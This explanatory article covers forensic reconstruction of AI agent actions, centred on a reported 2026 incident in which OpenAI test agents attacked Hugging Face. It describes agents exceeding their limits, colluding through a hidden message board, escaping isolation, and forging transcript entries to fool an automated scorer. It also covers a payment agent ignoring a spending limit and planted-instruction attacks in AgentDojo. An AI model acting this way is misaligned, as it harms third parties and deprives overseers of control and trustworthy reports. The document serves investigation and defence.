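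Some errors will be found only when a person reports them. According to Microsoft, an analyst can open an incident by hand when no rule has fired, for example after a tip from another team. A reviewer could open one for the customer's complaint in the same way, and would have the same place for notes and evidence as for any other incident.

The labels for closing an incident fit agents less well. "True positive" and "false positive" describe whether an attack happened. The wrong charge in Dana's case was not an attack, but calling it a false positive would hide a real loss. Reviewers could record separately whether the agent had permission, whether it followed its instructions and whether anyone was harmed. The payment agent had a valid key, but it ignored a limit Dana had set and cost a customer money. The invoice agent did what Dana asked and harmed nobody, though the company may still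 object to her giving it her password.

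## From timeline entries to supported findings

A reviewer has to establish what an agent did before judging whether it had permission or caused harm. The timeline supplies the material for this, but the reviewer still has to do the reasoning. Breitinger and colleagues model the route from an event to an examiner's conclusion in four parts, two covering what happened and two covering the attempt to reconstruct it.

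| Part of the model | What it contains | What commonly goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Period of the event, *T* = [*t*ₛ, *t*ₑ] | The real event *E* and its smaller steps, each of which changes files, logs or memory | A wrong clock, a crash, settings that log too little |
| Period afterwards, Δ = (*t*ₑ, *t*ₚ] | Later activity, up to the moment *t*ₚ when somebody preserves the data | Overwritten times, rotated logs, routine clean-up |
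| Timeline | The entries that tools can extract from what is left | A missing parser, a wrongly converted time zone |
| Inference | One or more inferred events, *E*′₁ to *E*′ₖ, that could each explain the entries | Overlooked explanations, preconceptions |

Suppose an agent deletes a file at 02:00 on Friday and a reviewer copies the disk at 09:00 on Monday. The deletion takes less than a second, but Δ, the time between the deletion and the copy, is 79 hours. In that time the agent software may discard its logs, and other programs keep changing the disk. The reviewer's timeline contains only the traces that survived and that some tool can read, mixed with traces of unrelated activity, and the reviewer has to infer from it what happened.

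Several histories could have produced the disk as it is, though only one did. In their survey, Breitinger and colleagues adopt an earlier definition of reconstruction error as the difference between the inferred history and the true one. An examiner can rarely quantify that difference, but can name other events that would also explain the entries. The true event may still be missing from that list, for instance because the examiner doesn't know how some program behaves after an update. Breitinger and colleagues also note that researchers have written much more about building timelines than about forming and testing explanations.

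### Listing explanations and testing them

Casey's lecture slides *Handling Error and Uncertainty in Forensic Computing* (2025) divide the work into seven stages. The examiner makes initial observations, lists plausible explanations, ranks them, predicts what other traces each would have left, looks for those traces, assesses how strong the evidence is in light of each explanation, and reports the result. The order matters because an examiner who writes down the predictions before searching can't quietly adjust them to fit what turns up.

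In an invented case, Dana finds on Monday morning that a folder of old invoices, /srv/shop/invoices/old, has disappeared from her server. The backup from 23:00 on Sunday still contains it. An AI agent was working on the server overnight, and the timeline has three entries of interest, all stamped by the same clock:

| Time | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 02:16:00 | Scheduler log | Start of the nightly clean-up script |
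| 02:16:31 | Agent's transcript | Start of the command `rm -r old`, which deletes a folder called "old" |
| 02:16:57 | File system | Last change to the folder /srv/shop/invoices |

The agent is the obvious suspect, but its command doesn't give a full path, so the folder it deleted depends on the directory it ran in. The invoice folder's last-modified time doesn't rule out the agent, because a later change to the folder would have overwritten an earlier time. The reviewer lists three explanations and the evidence each should have left, then opens the operating system's audit log, which neither the agent nor the script can write to.

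| Explanation | What it should have left | What the reviewer finds |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's command ran in the invoice folder | A deletion there by the agent's account at about 02:16:31 | The command ran in /srv/shop/build and deleted a folder called "old" there |
| The clean-up script deleted the folder | A deletion by the script's account, and a rule in the script that covers the folder | A deletion by that account at 02:16:57; the script removes folders unchanged for 400 days |
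| A person deleted or moved the folder | An open login session, or the same files somewhere else | No session between 23:00 and 02:17, and no copy on the server |

A routine job can cause a one-off loss when the thing it acts on has changed. This folder had passed the 400-day limit only on Sunday, so the script's runs on the other nights, when nothing went missing, were not a reason for the reviewer to dismiss it at the start.

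Without the audit log, both the agent and the script would remain possible explanations for the deletion. The time of the last change would favour the script, since a deletion by the agent should have left that time as 02:16:31 unless something else changed the folder afterwards. The script's start at 02:16:00 would favour neither, because the script starts at that time every night regardless of what deletes the folder. If the script deleted the folder, it must have started, but its start doesn't make it likely that it deleted the folder. Inferring otherwise would be "transposing the conditional", which Casey warns against in the slides.

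### Wording the strength of the evidence

Breitinger and colleagues suggest testing explanations with Casey's strength-of-evidence scale, the C-Scale. The examiner assigns the evidence one of seven values in light of each explanation.

| Value | Evidence in light of the explanation (shortened) |
|---|---|
| C0 | Contradicts known facts |
| C1 | Highly questionable, with very strong conflicts |
| C2 | A single source that is not difficult to tamper with |
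| C3 | Sources that are harder to tamper with, but too little evidence for a firm conclusion, or unexplained inconsistencies |
| C4 | Several independent sources that are much harder to tamper with and agree strongly |
| C5 | Still stronger sources and agreement, with small uncertainties such as a possible clock error or lost data |
| C6 | Tamper-proof or tamper-evident, with extremely strong agreement |

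In Dana's case, C4 is defensible for the script because the audit log matches the script's own rule. The two sources aren't fully independent, since both are on one server and an administrator could have altered both. A copy of the audit log on another machine would strengthen the finding. For the agent's command, the evidence supports no more than C1. Without the audit log, the reviewer would have to rate the script C3 and the agent's command C2, because the command's only trace would be a transcript that the agent may have been able to edit.

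The scale mainly grades how hard the sources are to alter and how well they agree, not whether a trace separates one explanation from another. The scheduler log may be hard to tamper with, but its entry for 02:16:00 doesn't show who deleted the folder. An examiner who considered only the script could collect several such entries and arrive at a high value. The scale therefore works only after someone has listed the rival explanations. AlBusaidi, Mat Kiah and Abdul Waha's *Toward a unified methodology for preliminary digital evidence assessment* builds the scale into a fixed procedure of observation, hypothesis generation and inference, and adds Bayesian reasoning to make examiners' assessments more consistent.

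Casey asks examiners to use the scale's exact wording in their reports because judges and other readers can't assess the traces themselves. The slides advise against both flat conclusions ("the subject did ABC") and vague ones ("appears to be ABC"). Some inferences also look like facts. For example, an examiner who writes that two people did not communicate knows only that the extraction found no messages between them.

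Dana's reviewer might write, "The evidence that the clean-up script deleted the folder is C4, but the evidence that the agent's command deleted it is C1, because the audit log shows that the command ran in another folder."

### Nearness in time, labels and first theories

The 26 seconds between the agent's command and the last change to the invoice folder don't prove that the command caused the change. OSDFIR classes the mistake of treating closeness in time as proof as a form of information underflow, in which the analyst has the entries but not the information that would connect them. To claim a cause, a reviewer needs evidence linking the two events, such as a process that started another process or a file that one program wrote and the other read. Being adjacent in a transcript isn't enough either. If an agent reads a web page and then edits a settings file, the page may have prompted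 the edit, or the agent may already have planned it. The reviewer can check whether the edit contains a value that first appeared on that page.

Tools encourage another error when they present an interpretation as data. Breitinger and colleagues give the example of a program that reports a Google search. The disk contains search data, from which an examiner has to infer that somebody searched. Browsers can copy history between a person's devices, for instance, so the search may have taken place on a phone.

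Casey describes a murder case in which a forensic report used an iPhone's "frequent locations", a list of places where the phone has repeatedly stopped, to put the defendant's phone at the scene at the time of the killing. The phone stored a centre point two doors away from the scene, with an uncertainty of 43 metres. Despite their names, the "entry" and "exit" timestamps fall between three minutes and an hour after the phone arrives or leaves, so a recorded exit at 21:00 would fit a phone that had left at any time from 20:00 to 20:57.

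In another of Casey's examples, an examiner states as a certainty that a user backdated a computer on a particular day. Windows can produce the same trace on its own through file tunneling, which gives a newly saved file the old metadata of the file it replaces. The examiner had no trace of a deliberate act. Labels in agent records can be misread in a similar way. A tool call with the status "success" probably ended without an error, but an email it sent may still have gone to the wrong person.

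Examiners who expect a certain answer may also favour entries that fit it and overlook the rest, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. The Justice Gap, a legal magazine, quotes a 2019 editorial in *Science* by Itiel Dror, who studies bias among forensic experts. Dror argued that these experts see too much irrelevant information, such as a suspect's criminal record or confession, mainly because they work with the police and prosecution. The bias can then spread from one part of an investigation to another (a "bias cascade") and grow stronger as it spreads (a "bias snowball").

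A cascade could easily have started in Dana's case. If her first message to the reviewer had been "the agent deleted my invoices", the reviewer might have searched the transcript for deletions, found one at 02:16:31 and stopped. Nothing in the transcript would have corrected the mistake. A better first message would be "this folder was there at 23:00 and gone by morning", which gives the reviewer the same starting point without naming a suspect. When the stakes justify it, a second reviewer can work from the records without seeing the first one's conclusion.

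### Language models as readers of a timeline

A language model can read far faster than a person, so it is tempting to have one do the reading. Studiawan, Breitinger and Scanlon (2025), in *Towards a standardized methodology and dataset for evaluating LLM-based digital forensic timeline*, tested GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, on a Plaso timeline. They recorded a session on a Windows 11 machine in which a user downloaded Firefox, searched for information about SQL injection (an attack on databases) and shut the machine down. The full timeline was too long for the model, so it got about 2,000 lines. For three tasks the researchers prepared reference answers and ran the test with and without extra help. (A fourth task, drawing charts of activity, had no score.)

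They scored the answers with BLEU and ROUGE, two measures of how far a text uses the same words as a reference. ROUGE-1, for example, is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the answer:

ROUGE-1 = matching words / words in the reference

If the reference is "He was born in 2000" and the answer is "He is 25", only "He" matches, and the score is 1/5 = 0.2, even if both sentences are true of the same person. BLEU works from the other side. It measures how much of the answer's wording occurs in the reference and penalises answers that are too short. The BLEU scores were:

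| Task | Without help | With help | Form of the help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding entries that contain given terms | 0.847 | 1.000 | The exact search command |
| Finding suspicious entries | 0.147 | 0.945 | A list of keywords to look for |
| Summarising one type of event | 0.077 | 0.999 | A program that produces the summary |

Neither column measures how well the model reads a timeline. In the last task, the researchers produced the reference answer with a program, checked the answer by hand, and gave the model the same program, so a score of 0.999 means that the model ran the program correctly. The researchers likewise describe the model in this setting as an automation agent, not an interpreter of events. The low scores are also hard to interpret. On its own, the model searched for sensible words such as "delete", "wipe" and "malware", but the reference answers contained other events.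 A model could also lose points for giving a useful answer in different words.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models are much stronger and can read longer texts. But a timeline still has to be split when the record of one night runs to millions of entries, and a slice could then contain an effect without its cause. For example, a slice could include the charge Dana's agent made to a customer at 03:12 but not the settings file it copied at 22:41, which led to the charge.

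Missing records create a more dangerous weakness. *HunterAgent* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an intruder who takes over an Nginx web server process, opens a command shell and plants remote-control code in svchost.exe, a standard Windows program that runs system services. The intruder then wipes the security log, leaving only an alert about Nginx and a connection from svchost.exe to the intruder's server.

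The researchers gave the case to an agent that used GPT-4o and could search the logs freely. It reported that Nginx had injected code directly into svchost.exe, but no record showed this, and the operating system's rules would not have allowed it. The model had evidence for the start and end of the sequence and made up the step between them.

HunterAgent splits the job between a language model and a separate program with fixed rules. The model may suggest missing steps, but it may not invent identifiers such as process numbers or network addresses. The program then tries to match each suggested step to a surviving record, comparing details such as the user, the start time and the chain of parent processes. In the Nginx case, the model suggested that the intruder had gone through two command shells, bash and PowerShell. The program found a trace of PowerShell in a logging system that the intruder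 hadn't wiped. It found nothing for bash, so HunterAgent listed that step separately from the verified links, as a lead for an investigator.

Zhao and colleagues compared several approaches on 40 staged attacks whose logs the attackers had partly suppressed or altered. Precision is the share of reported links that occurred, and recall is the share of real links that the system reported.

| Approach | Precision | Recall | Chains with an impossible link |
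|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules only (MAGIC) | 98.8% | 26.2% | 0.4% |
| Unconstrained GPT-4o agent | 46.2% | 78.4% | 61.5% |
| HunterAgent, with the model checking its own suggestions | 64.8% | 76.1% | 28.6% |
| HunterAgent, with the separate program | 91.3% | 82.7% | 6.4% |

The rules-only system almost never reported a false link, but it stopped at the gaps. The unconstrained agent continued past them, but more than half of its links were false. Asking the model to criticise its own suggestions helped much less than checking them against records. The last column counts only impossible links, such as an effect before its cause. Precision is the better guide because it also accounts for links that were possible but never occurred. By that measure, roughly one in eleven of HunterAgent's links was still false.

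The method also needs at least one source of records that the intruder didn't control. On a public dataset, forged network records raised HunterAgent's share of impossible chains from 7.0% to 14.6%. With 70% of the same dataset's logs removed, HunterAgent recovered only 27.3% of the links, but it ended 95.7% of investigations by reporting insufficient evidence, which is the right way to fail in a forensic report. A newer model in place of GPT-4o might invent fewer links, although newer models still tend to fill gaps.

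### Evidence binding

Yun and colleagues tested two newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on the narrower question of which record an agent's citation refers to. They used saved runs from AgentDojo Banking, a test environment in which an agent carries out tasks at a simulated bank and some of the documents it reads may contain an attacker's instructions. Before each tool call, the agent had to write a paragraph about the action, a note, and a field called Basis, which listed the inputs it relied on by short labels such as "in-3".

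The researchers considered 96 runs, half of them with a planted instruction, and chose them without regard to whether the attack had worked. A fixed rule picked one action and one value from each run, and 64 runs had a suitable action. In one case, the agent reads a bill that contains the recipient's account number, and then sends money to that account with "in-3" as its Basis. The readers had three questions to answer:

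1. Does the account number occur in the user's own request?
2. Which earlier outside records contain it?
3. Which of those records does the Basis cite?

For a value *s* and an action *a*, the answer to the second question is a set of record locations:

*H*(*s*, *a*) = locations of all outside records before *a* that contain *s*

Let *B*ₐ be the labels in the Basis, and let *m*(*b*) be the location that label *b* refers to. The answer to the third question keeps only the locations in both sets:

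*J*(*s*, *a*) = *H*(*s*, *a*) ∩ {*m*(*b*) : *b* ∈ *B*ₐ}

In the example, *H* contains the result of the file-reading call. *J* also contains it, but only because *m* links "in-3" to that result. Without *m*, a reader could only guess at the link.

The researchers therefore made two packets of evidence for each case. Both contained the tool log and the agent's account of its action, and the only difference was that one also contained a binding table linking each label to a location. Neither included the user's request, so the correct answer to the first question was always "insufficient evidence".

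Yun and colleagues score an answer in two ways. *Agreement with the full record* means the answer matches the one worked out mechanically from everything the run saved, including material the reader never saw. *Support* means the answer is exactly what the visible packet justifies. If the packet isn't enough to settle the question, the supported answer is to say so. An *unsupported assertion* is a definite claim that goes beyond the packet. In the case of the bill, Sonnet named the right record with and without the table, so its answer agreed with the full record both times, but it was supported only with the table.

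In 28 of the 64 cases, nobody could answer the third question without the table. The results in those cases were:

| Reader and packet | Correctly reported insufficient evidence | Supported findings | Unsupported assertions | Unsupported assertions that were correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, no table | 2 | 0 | 26 | 22 |
| Sonnet, table | 0 | 24 | 4 | 0 |
| Luna, no table | 7 | 0 | 21 | 12 |
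| Luna, table | 0 | 21 | 5 | 0 |

Sonnet had correctly found every location of every value, so it wasn't reading carelessly. It concluded slightly more than the evidence supported, and was usually right. Across all 64 cases, the table raised the number of Sonnet's supported answers to this question from 26 to 49, but the number that agreed with the full record rose only from 46 to 49. Measuring agreement alone would have shown almost no benefit from the table.

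Checking one model's answer against a second model's is a weak safeguard. In 11 cases without the table, both models made the same correct but unsupported guess, and people comparing the answers would probably have taken the match as confirmation. The researchers also replaced labels such as "in-3" with random ones, in case the numbers were prompting guesses. Without the table, Sonnet still made 26 unsupported assertions, while Luna's fell from 21 to 14.

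Even with the table, each reader gave 15 unsupported answers to the third question across the 64 cases. Common errors were naming an extra record and reporting insufficient evidence when the packet contained enough to answer. Results did not consistently improve on the 36 cases that didn't need the table.

A simple program did better than either model. It searched for the exact value in earlier records, looked up the labels in the table if there was one, and reported insufficient evidence if a necessary label was missing. It gave the supported answer in all 64 cases with either packet, but many of those answers name no source. With the table, 24 identify one or more records, 22 are correctly empty, and 18 report that the agent supplied no Basis. This works because the questions need only exact text matching. The program would miss an account number that the agent had reformatted, and it couldn't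 judge whether a paragraph supports a decision. It makes sense for reviewers to let a program check whatever it can, and to use the model and their own judgment for the rest.

The experiment is small, with 64 cases drawn from 13 tasks in one simulated bank. Each reader answered once per case and packet, and no human investigators took part. Yun and colleagues chose Sonnet after seeing Luna's results. They also removed the bindings themselves, so the study can't show how often real agent software fails to save them.

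### What an agent's stated reasons can establish

Even a citation with a sound binding establishes only that the agent named a record, not that the record influenced the agent or gave permission for the action. Likewise, the reasons an agent writes down before, during or after its work don't establish what influenced it or whether it had permission to act.

| Statement | What it establishes | What needs other evidence |
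|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before a call that mentions Dana's spending limit | The agent had information about the limit at that point | Whether the limit affected its choice |
| A note that cites the supplier's bill | The agent named the bill as its source | Whether the bill authorised the payment, or caused it |
| "I have sent the correction" in the final report | The agent made this claim | Whether the correction left, which the proxy or mail gateway may show |
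| An apology for deleting a folder | The agent accepted blame | Whether it deleted the folder |

Such statements are still useful. If the agent mentioned the limit before the payment, the reviewer can rule out that it never received the limit, and can look next at any document the agent cited. The time of a statement also matters, because reasoning that the software saved before an action can't have been made up to fit the result, whereas a closing report could have been.

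An explanation that an agent gives the next morning is even weaker. The agent has no memory of the night beyond its saved records, so if Dana asks whether it deleted her invoices, it can only infer an answer from them. It would find `rm -r old` at 02:16:31 and wrongly confess, drawing the same conclusion as a hasty reviewer.

Yun and colleagues report a few cases in which an agent's stated sources left out the most important one. In a separate set of 54 runs with planted instructions, four ended with an unauthorised action that the researchers could connect to an earlier input. All four involved GPT-5.4 mini and the same bill-paying task. In each, the Basis for the action omitted the document with the planted text, although two of the agents had cited it earlier in the run. Four runs of one task can't show how common such omissions are, but a reviewer who opened only the records cited for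 the action would have missed the source of the attack in all four. Attackers can also target the explanation directly, and some of the planted texts in the main set of runs included an instruction to conceal.

The agent's account also didn't make it easier to find where a value came from. Luna located the value correctly in 60 of 64 cases with a plain tool log and in 55 when the account was added, while Sonnet went from 64 to 63. These differences are too small to show that the account did harm. The account had a much larger effect on the third question, which record the agent had cited. With only the tool log, both readers correctly reported in all 64 cases that they couldn't tell. With the account but no table, Luna made 27 unsupported assertions and Sonnet 28. The fluent explanation gave them more to draw conclusions from, but not the records needed to support them.

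A reviewer can test whether a document caused an action by repeating the run without the document and seeing whether the action disappears. Yun and colleagues tried this in the only case that qualified. The unauthorised action didn't occur in two repeats without the suspected input, but it didn't occur in two unchanged repeats either, so the comparison was inconclusive. If an agent acts differently from run to run, the test needs many repeats of both versions, and may need hundreds if the action is rare.

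## Reconstructing the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026 OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can attack software. Each agent gets a program with a known vulnerability and has to exploit it to capture a secret piece of data, the flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. But about 1,200 of them found one another through Artifactory, an internal server for software packages, and used it as a message board. Some got onto the internet, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran commands inside its production systems from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI didn't find evidence that its agents were involved until 20 July.

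The attack left two sets of records. Hugging Face had traces of what the agents did to its systems, while OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, including their reasoning, and the messages they sent one another.

### Hugging Face's timeline

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, when it still didn't know whose agents had attacked it. Its full technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), followed on 27 July and covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July.

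Much of the evidence came from a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet. The agents had taken it over and ran the attack from there. According to the timeline's summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face's responders retrieved some of the agents' logs from this sandbox while stopping the intrusion. They mapped the logs to shell commands and to answers submitted to the test, then matched them with Hugging Face's own logs from the machines that process datasets.

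The sandbox logs record what the agents tried, and the platform logs help show what resulted. An attempt with no matching platform record may have failed, been a decoy, or touched something that Hugging Face doesn't log.

Many of the records were unreadable at first because the agents had split, compressed and encrypted much of what they sent. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports that an ordinary scan of the logs recovered only 25% of the secrets the agents had handled. The analysts recovered four times as many once they had reproduced the encryption key. Hugging Face says it deciphered most of the encrypted material, so some remains unread.

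Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay of the attack, records 17,613 actions and groups them into about 6,280 clusters, nine phases and two stages. The first stage covers the agents' route to the Modal sandbox, and the second covers the intrusion into Hugging Face itself. The replay shows each phase as running from its first action to its last, so phases can overlap.

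The clusters are harder to assess because neither the replay nor the summary gives the rule for forming them. They average 2.8 actions each, so a cluster is probably one small step, such as a command and its retries. The replay streams only representative commands, so a reader can't use it to check the grouping. Hargreaves and Patterson's high-level events were easier to check because each one kept references to the entries it was based on.

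Hugging Face removed live credentials, hostnames and technical indicators from what it published or replaced them with generic ones, but showed the techniques as it had observed them. The redactions protect the company, but they also prevent other possible victims from searching their own logs for the missing addresses.

The summary counts only the actions that Hugging Face could recover, and it presents the agents' motive as an inference. The company also had to correct its account of the duration. According to Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the recovered campaign lasted about four and a half days, but the activity inside Hugging Face lasted only about two and a half. The correct duration matters for deciding which logs to preserve and determining which safeguards were active at the time.

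noze reports that network flow logs rule out a bulk copy of an internal database the agents had read, and that the published software packages match their expected hashes. These negative findings are among the firmest because they don't depend on the agents' own logs, which might be incomplete.

Hugging Face used language models for much of this work. It first sent the logs to commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own machines. The disclosure says the analysis took hours instead of days, but it gives no error rate.

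### Six days at OpenAI

Outside researchers also got to read the agents' own account of the intrusion. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They report on this work in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

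OpenAI set the investigation's date range, 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts the investigators read date from 7 July or later. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. OpenAI didn't pay the investigators, but it gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000, and it could remove anything non-public from their report. They say the removals took out nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. They also admit that they didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders, which affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings.

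For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain. The investigators objected that this set was incomplete. For the third visit, OpenAI added all 1,196 ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that contained the message board's address. The two sets overlapped somewhat, so the total was about 1,300.

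The wider search let the investigators examine how many agents knew about the attack but stayed out, which transcripts chosen for signs of the attack can't show. They selected agents by their use of the board and counted 533 that had been on it for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90% of these joined in, some perhaps only briefly.

The other main source was a copy of the message board. The agents had written their messages as folder names in the package server's cache, which held about 20 million files and folders. Of these entries, 1.2 million began with "zz", the prefix the agents used for their messages. The investigators worked out that most of the 1.2 million were fragments of about 6,000 files, and that about 63,000 others were separate messages. With an OpenAI researcher, they examined the other 18.8 million entries and found nothing that looked like deliberate communication.

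To find out how much of the activity their transcripts covered, they picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the board's activity. But most of the transcripts lacked some of the agent's actions, often because a container had reset, so the set contained only a little over 90% of the board's activity. Nian and colleagues' coverage measure requires an independent record like the board, which few reviewers have.

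The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, which OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct in the time available. The investigators estimated the missing times and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls. Their hourly graphs are probably sound, but the estimates could not establish the order of events seconds apart, such as whether Dana's approval came before the upload.

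### Models reading about models

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (the pieces of words that models process), so the investigators could read only a small part. They used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model, to search the transcripts and pick out passages for them to read. These analysis agents often managed other agents, and they produced well over a thousand pages.

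The investigators caught several errors by the agents assisting them. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft graph, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third summarized how an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description, but did not make it clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had another agent review the case, it made the account worse by suggesting that the summary might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

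The humans also misread the word PHASEONE, which appeared throughout the messages. They took it for a stage of some large project and learned on the third visit that it was an agent's name.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the incident. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis, but they aren't confident they would have noticed any.

The agents believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had captured the flag, so they developed ways to make a transcript show one command while another ran. At least 96 of the transcripts used as evidence, about 7%, contain false entries of this kind. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". All the cases the investigators found were small tests like this one, and the transcripts still show how the agents set up the trick. But the investigators'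 automated search missed some cases, and a thorough forgery might not be visible.

OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. But the transcripts it gave the investigators contain altered entries, which is hard to reconcile with that claim unless graders and monitors read a different log. Wijk and colleagues guess that a scoring model would have read transcripts like the ones they were given.

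They call their answers to the seven questions preliminary, and the grounds for doubt vary:

| Question (shortened) | Answer | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part? | An internal research model (about 95% of agents) and GPT-5.6 Sol (about 5%) | A small share may have come from other models |
| What were the agents' instructions? | To solve ExploitGym tasks using only the intended vulnerability | They may also have treated requests from other agents as instructions |
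| What was the sequence of events? | Message board on 8 July, attack on 11 July, decline on 12 July | Estimated times; nobody knows why many runs ended together on 12 July |
| What was their reasoning? | They knew the attack was out of bounds, and joined to help their peers and the search for a cheat | Analysis agents chose and summarised many of the examples, perhaps too charitably |
| Did they conceal their actions? | Yes, from the automated scorer | Subtler alterations may have gone unnoticed |
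| Did they collaborate? | Yes, with over 70,000 messages and files | Some communication took place elsewhere |
| Did the test contribute? | Yes; its authors estimate that 30–40% of the targets are impossible to exploit as intended, which pushed agents to cheat | How training produced the behaviour was out of scope |

OpenAI had deactivated the internal research model after the incident, so the investigators could not question it or repeat a run to test what had caused an action. They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves. The investigation did not cover other targets, earlier incidents during training or the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems.

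OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator rights on the machines that ran it, so the agents may have affected this evidence. The investigators think it unlikely that agents deleted or edited messages to any important extent, but they can't rule it out.

### What each side's records could establish

OpenAI's report came out on 26 August, the same day as the investigators' report, and covers a longer period. The company reviewed the test runs, earlier training runs and files the agents had stored elsewhere, and the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate key findings. OpenAI could therefore trace the message boards back to May, which would not have been possible from Hugging Face's logs. That month, an agent in training left a note on the package server asking whether anyone had a certain file.

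Its figures also support the investigators' answer to the last question in the table. The 198 tasks that no model has ever solved make up 22% of the test's 898 tasks but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Placed side by side, the two sets of records agree well on timing. The daily counts come from noze's summary of Hugging Face's timeline.

| Day (UTC) | Actions in Hugging Face's timeline | What the records at OpenAI show |
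|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Agents begin large joint projects to trick the scorer |
| 10 July | 1,135 | An agent posts working Hugging Face credentials, but most messages still concern the scorer |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Messages peak, and hundreds of agents turn to Hugging Face |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Many runs end at once early in the day, and activity falls |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Agents lose access to Hugging Face |

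One series counts commands and the other tracks messages, and they come from different machines, so their shared peak on 11 July is good evidence that both are roughly right. OpenAI's data also suggests that Hugging Face saw so little activity on 10 July because most of the agents were working on something else.

Hugging Face had little evidence of who the attacker was. In its first disclosure, it supposed that the agents ran either on a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or on an unrestricted model with downloadable weights. Both guesses were wrong, because the main model was an unreleased one that OpenAI was running in its own test, with the model's cyber safeguards deliberately turned off.

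Hugging Face's logs also made it hard to count the attackers. The company described a swarm of short-lived sandboxes in its first disclosure but referred to "the agent" throughout its later summary. OpenAI's records show about 700 agents that shared tools, credentials and a base. Their commands arrived through the same sandbox, much as Dana and her agent appeared under one account.

The accounts differ most about motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to the test, and OpenAI's report gives much the same motive. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, and many were already sure that their own task had no legitimate solution. They thought they still needed a way to make the flag look honestly earned, and they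 hoped that records of other test runs on Hugging Face would help. The scorer did not check whether flags were honestly earned, so the ones they already had would have passed.

This reading is more convincing because it explains why agents that already had the answer kept going. But it depends on reasons the agents gave and on examples that analysis agents often chose. Hugging Face's logs show that the agents opened five datasets with solutions to ExploitGym and a related test, CyberGym, which is consistent with either motive.

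Hugging Face has stronger evidence than OpenAI of the effects of the agents' actions, because an agent's message that it had obtained some data is only a claim until a log from the system that held the data supports it. Each company's evidence also helps to explain the other's findings. According to noze, Hugging Face reported that the agents had opened a pull request, a proposal to change its code, but that a review found no unauthorised branches or commits. By OpenAI's account, the pull request was closed and its branch deleted without a merge, which probably explains why a later review found nothing.

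A third body of evidence had been on the public internet all along, in a link-shortening service that the agents used to store code in small pieces. Each link held one piece and the address of the next. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published on 25 September, describes how outside researchers came across a dozen such links, collected the service's links from the period of the attack and followed the chains to rebuild over 80,000 payloads of scripts and data.

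Hugging Face confirmed that the payloads matched material it already knew about. It had known that the agents used link shorteners, but not about this list of links. The links had stayed public for more than two months and contained credentials, which Hugging Face had revoked in July. The key to some of the encrypted payloads was in a different chain, so a reviewer who had not collected that chain could not have read them. A payload shows that an agent prepared a script, but not that the script ran or worked.

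### How long the activity went unnoticed

People at both companies had warnings before they understood what was happening. Around 26 May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent use a message board and reach the internet without permission. Later signals produced these responses:

| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI's monitoring detects a scan for open network services | Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run that uses Artifactory as a message board; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
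| 5 July | An alert follows the failure of Artifactory | Responders find that somebody has administrator control, take the server offline and preserve its storage; tests resume on 7 July |
| 9–13 July | Several of Hugging Face's security tools, including its SIEM, produce signals | The alerts don't get a high enough priority; Hugging Face cuts off access on 13 July |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring detects unusual identity-related requests | OpenAI stops the ExploitGym runs and investigates |

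The recovered campaign ran for four and a half days before Hugging Face ended it. OpenAI connected the campaign to its own agents on 20 July, eleven days after the first recovered action. OpenAI staff had first seen a message board nearly eight weeks before that date.

The June alert was the best chance to act earlier. The records were good enough for responders to identify both the test and the message board, but OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents still weren't aware of the board's existence or significance. The July responders found an intrusion, closed the route the agents had used and let the tests start again. Within a day or so the agents had found another way to leave messages.

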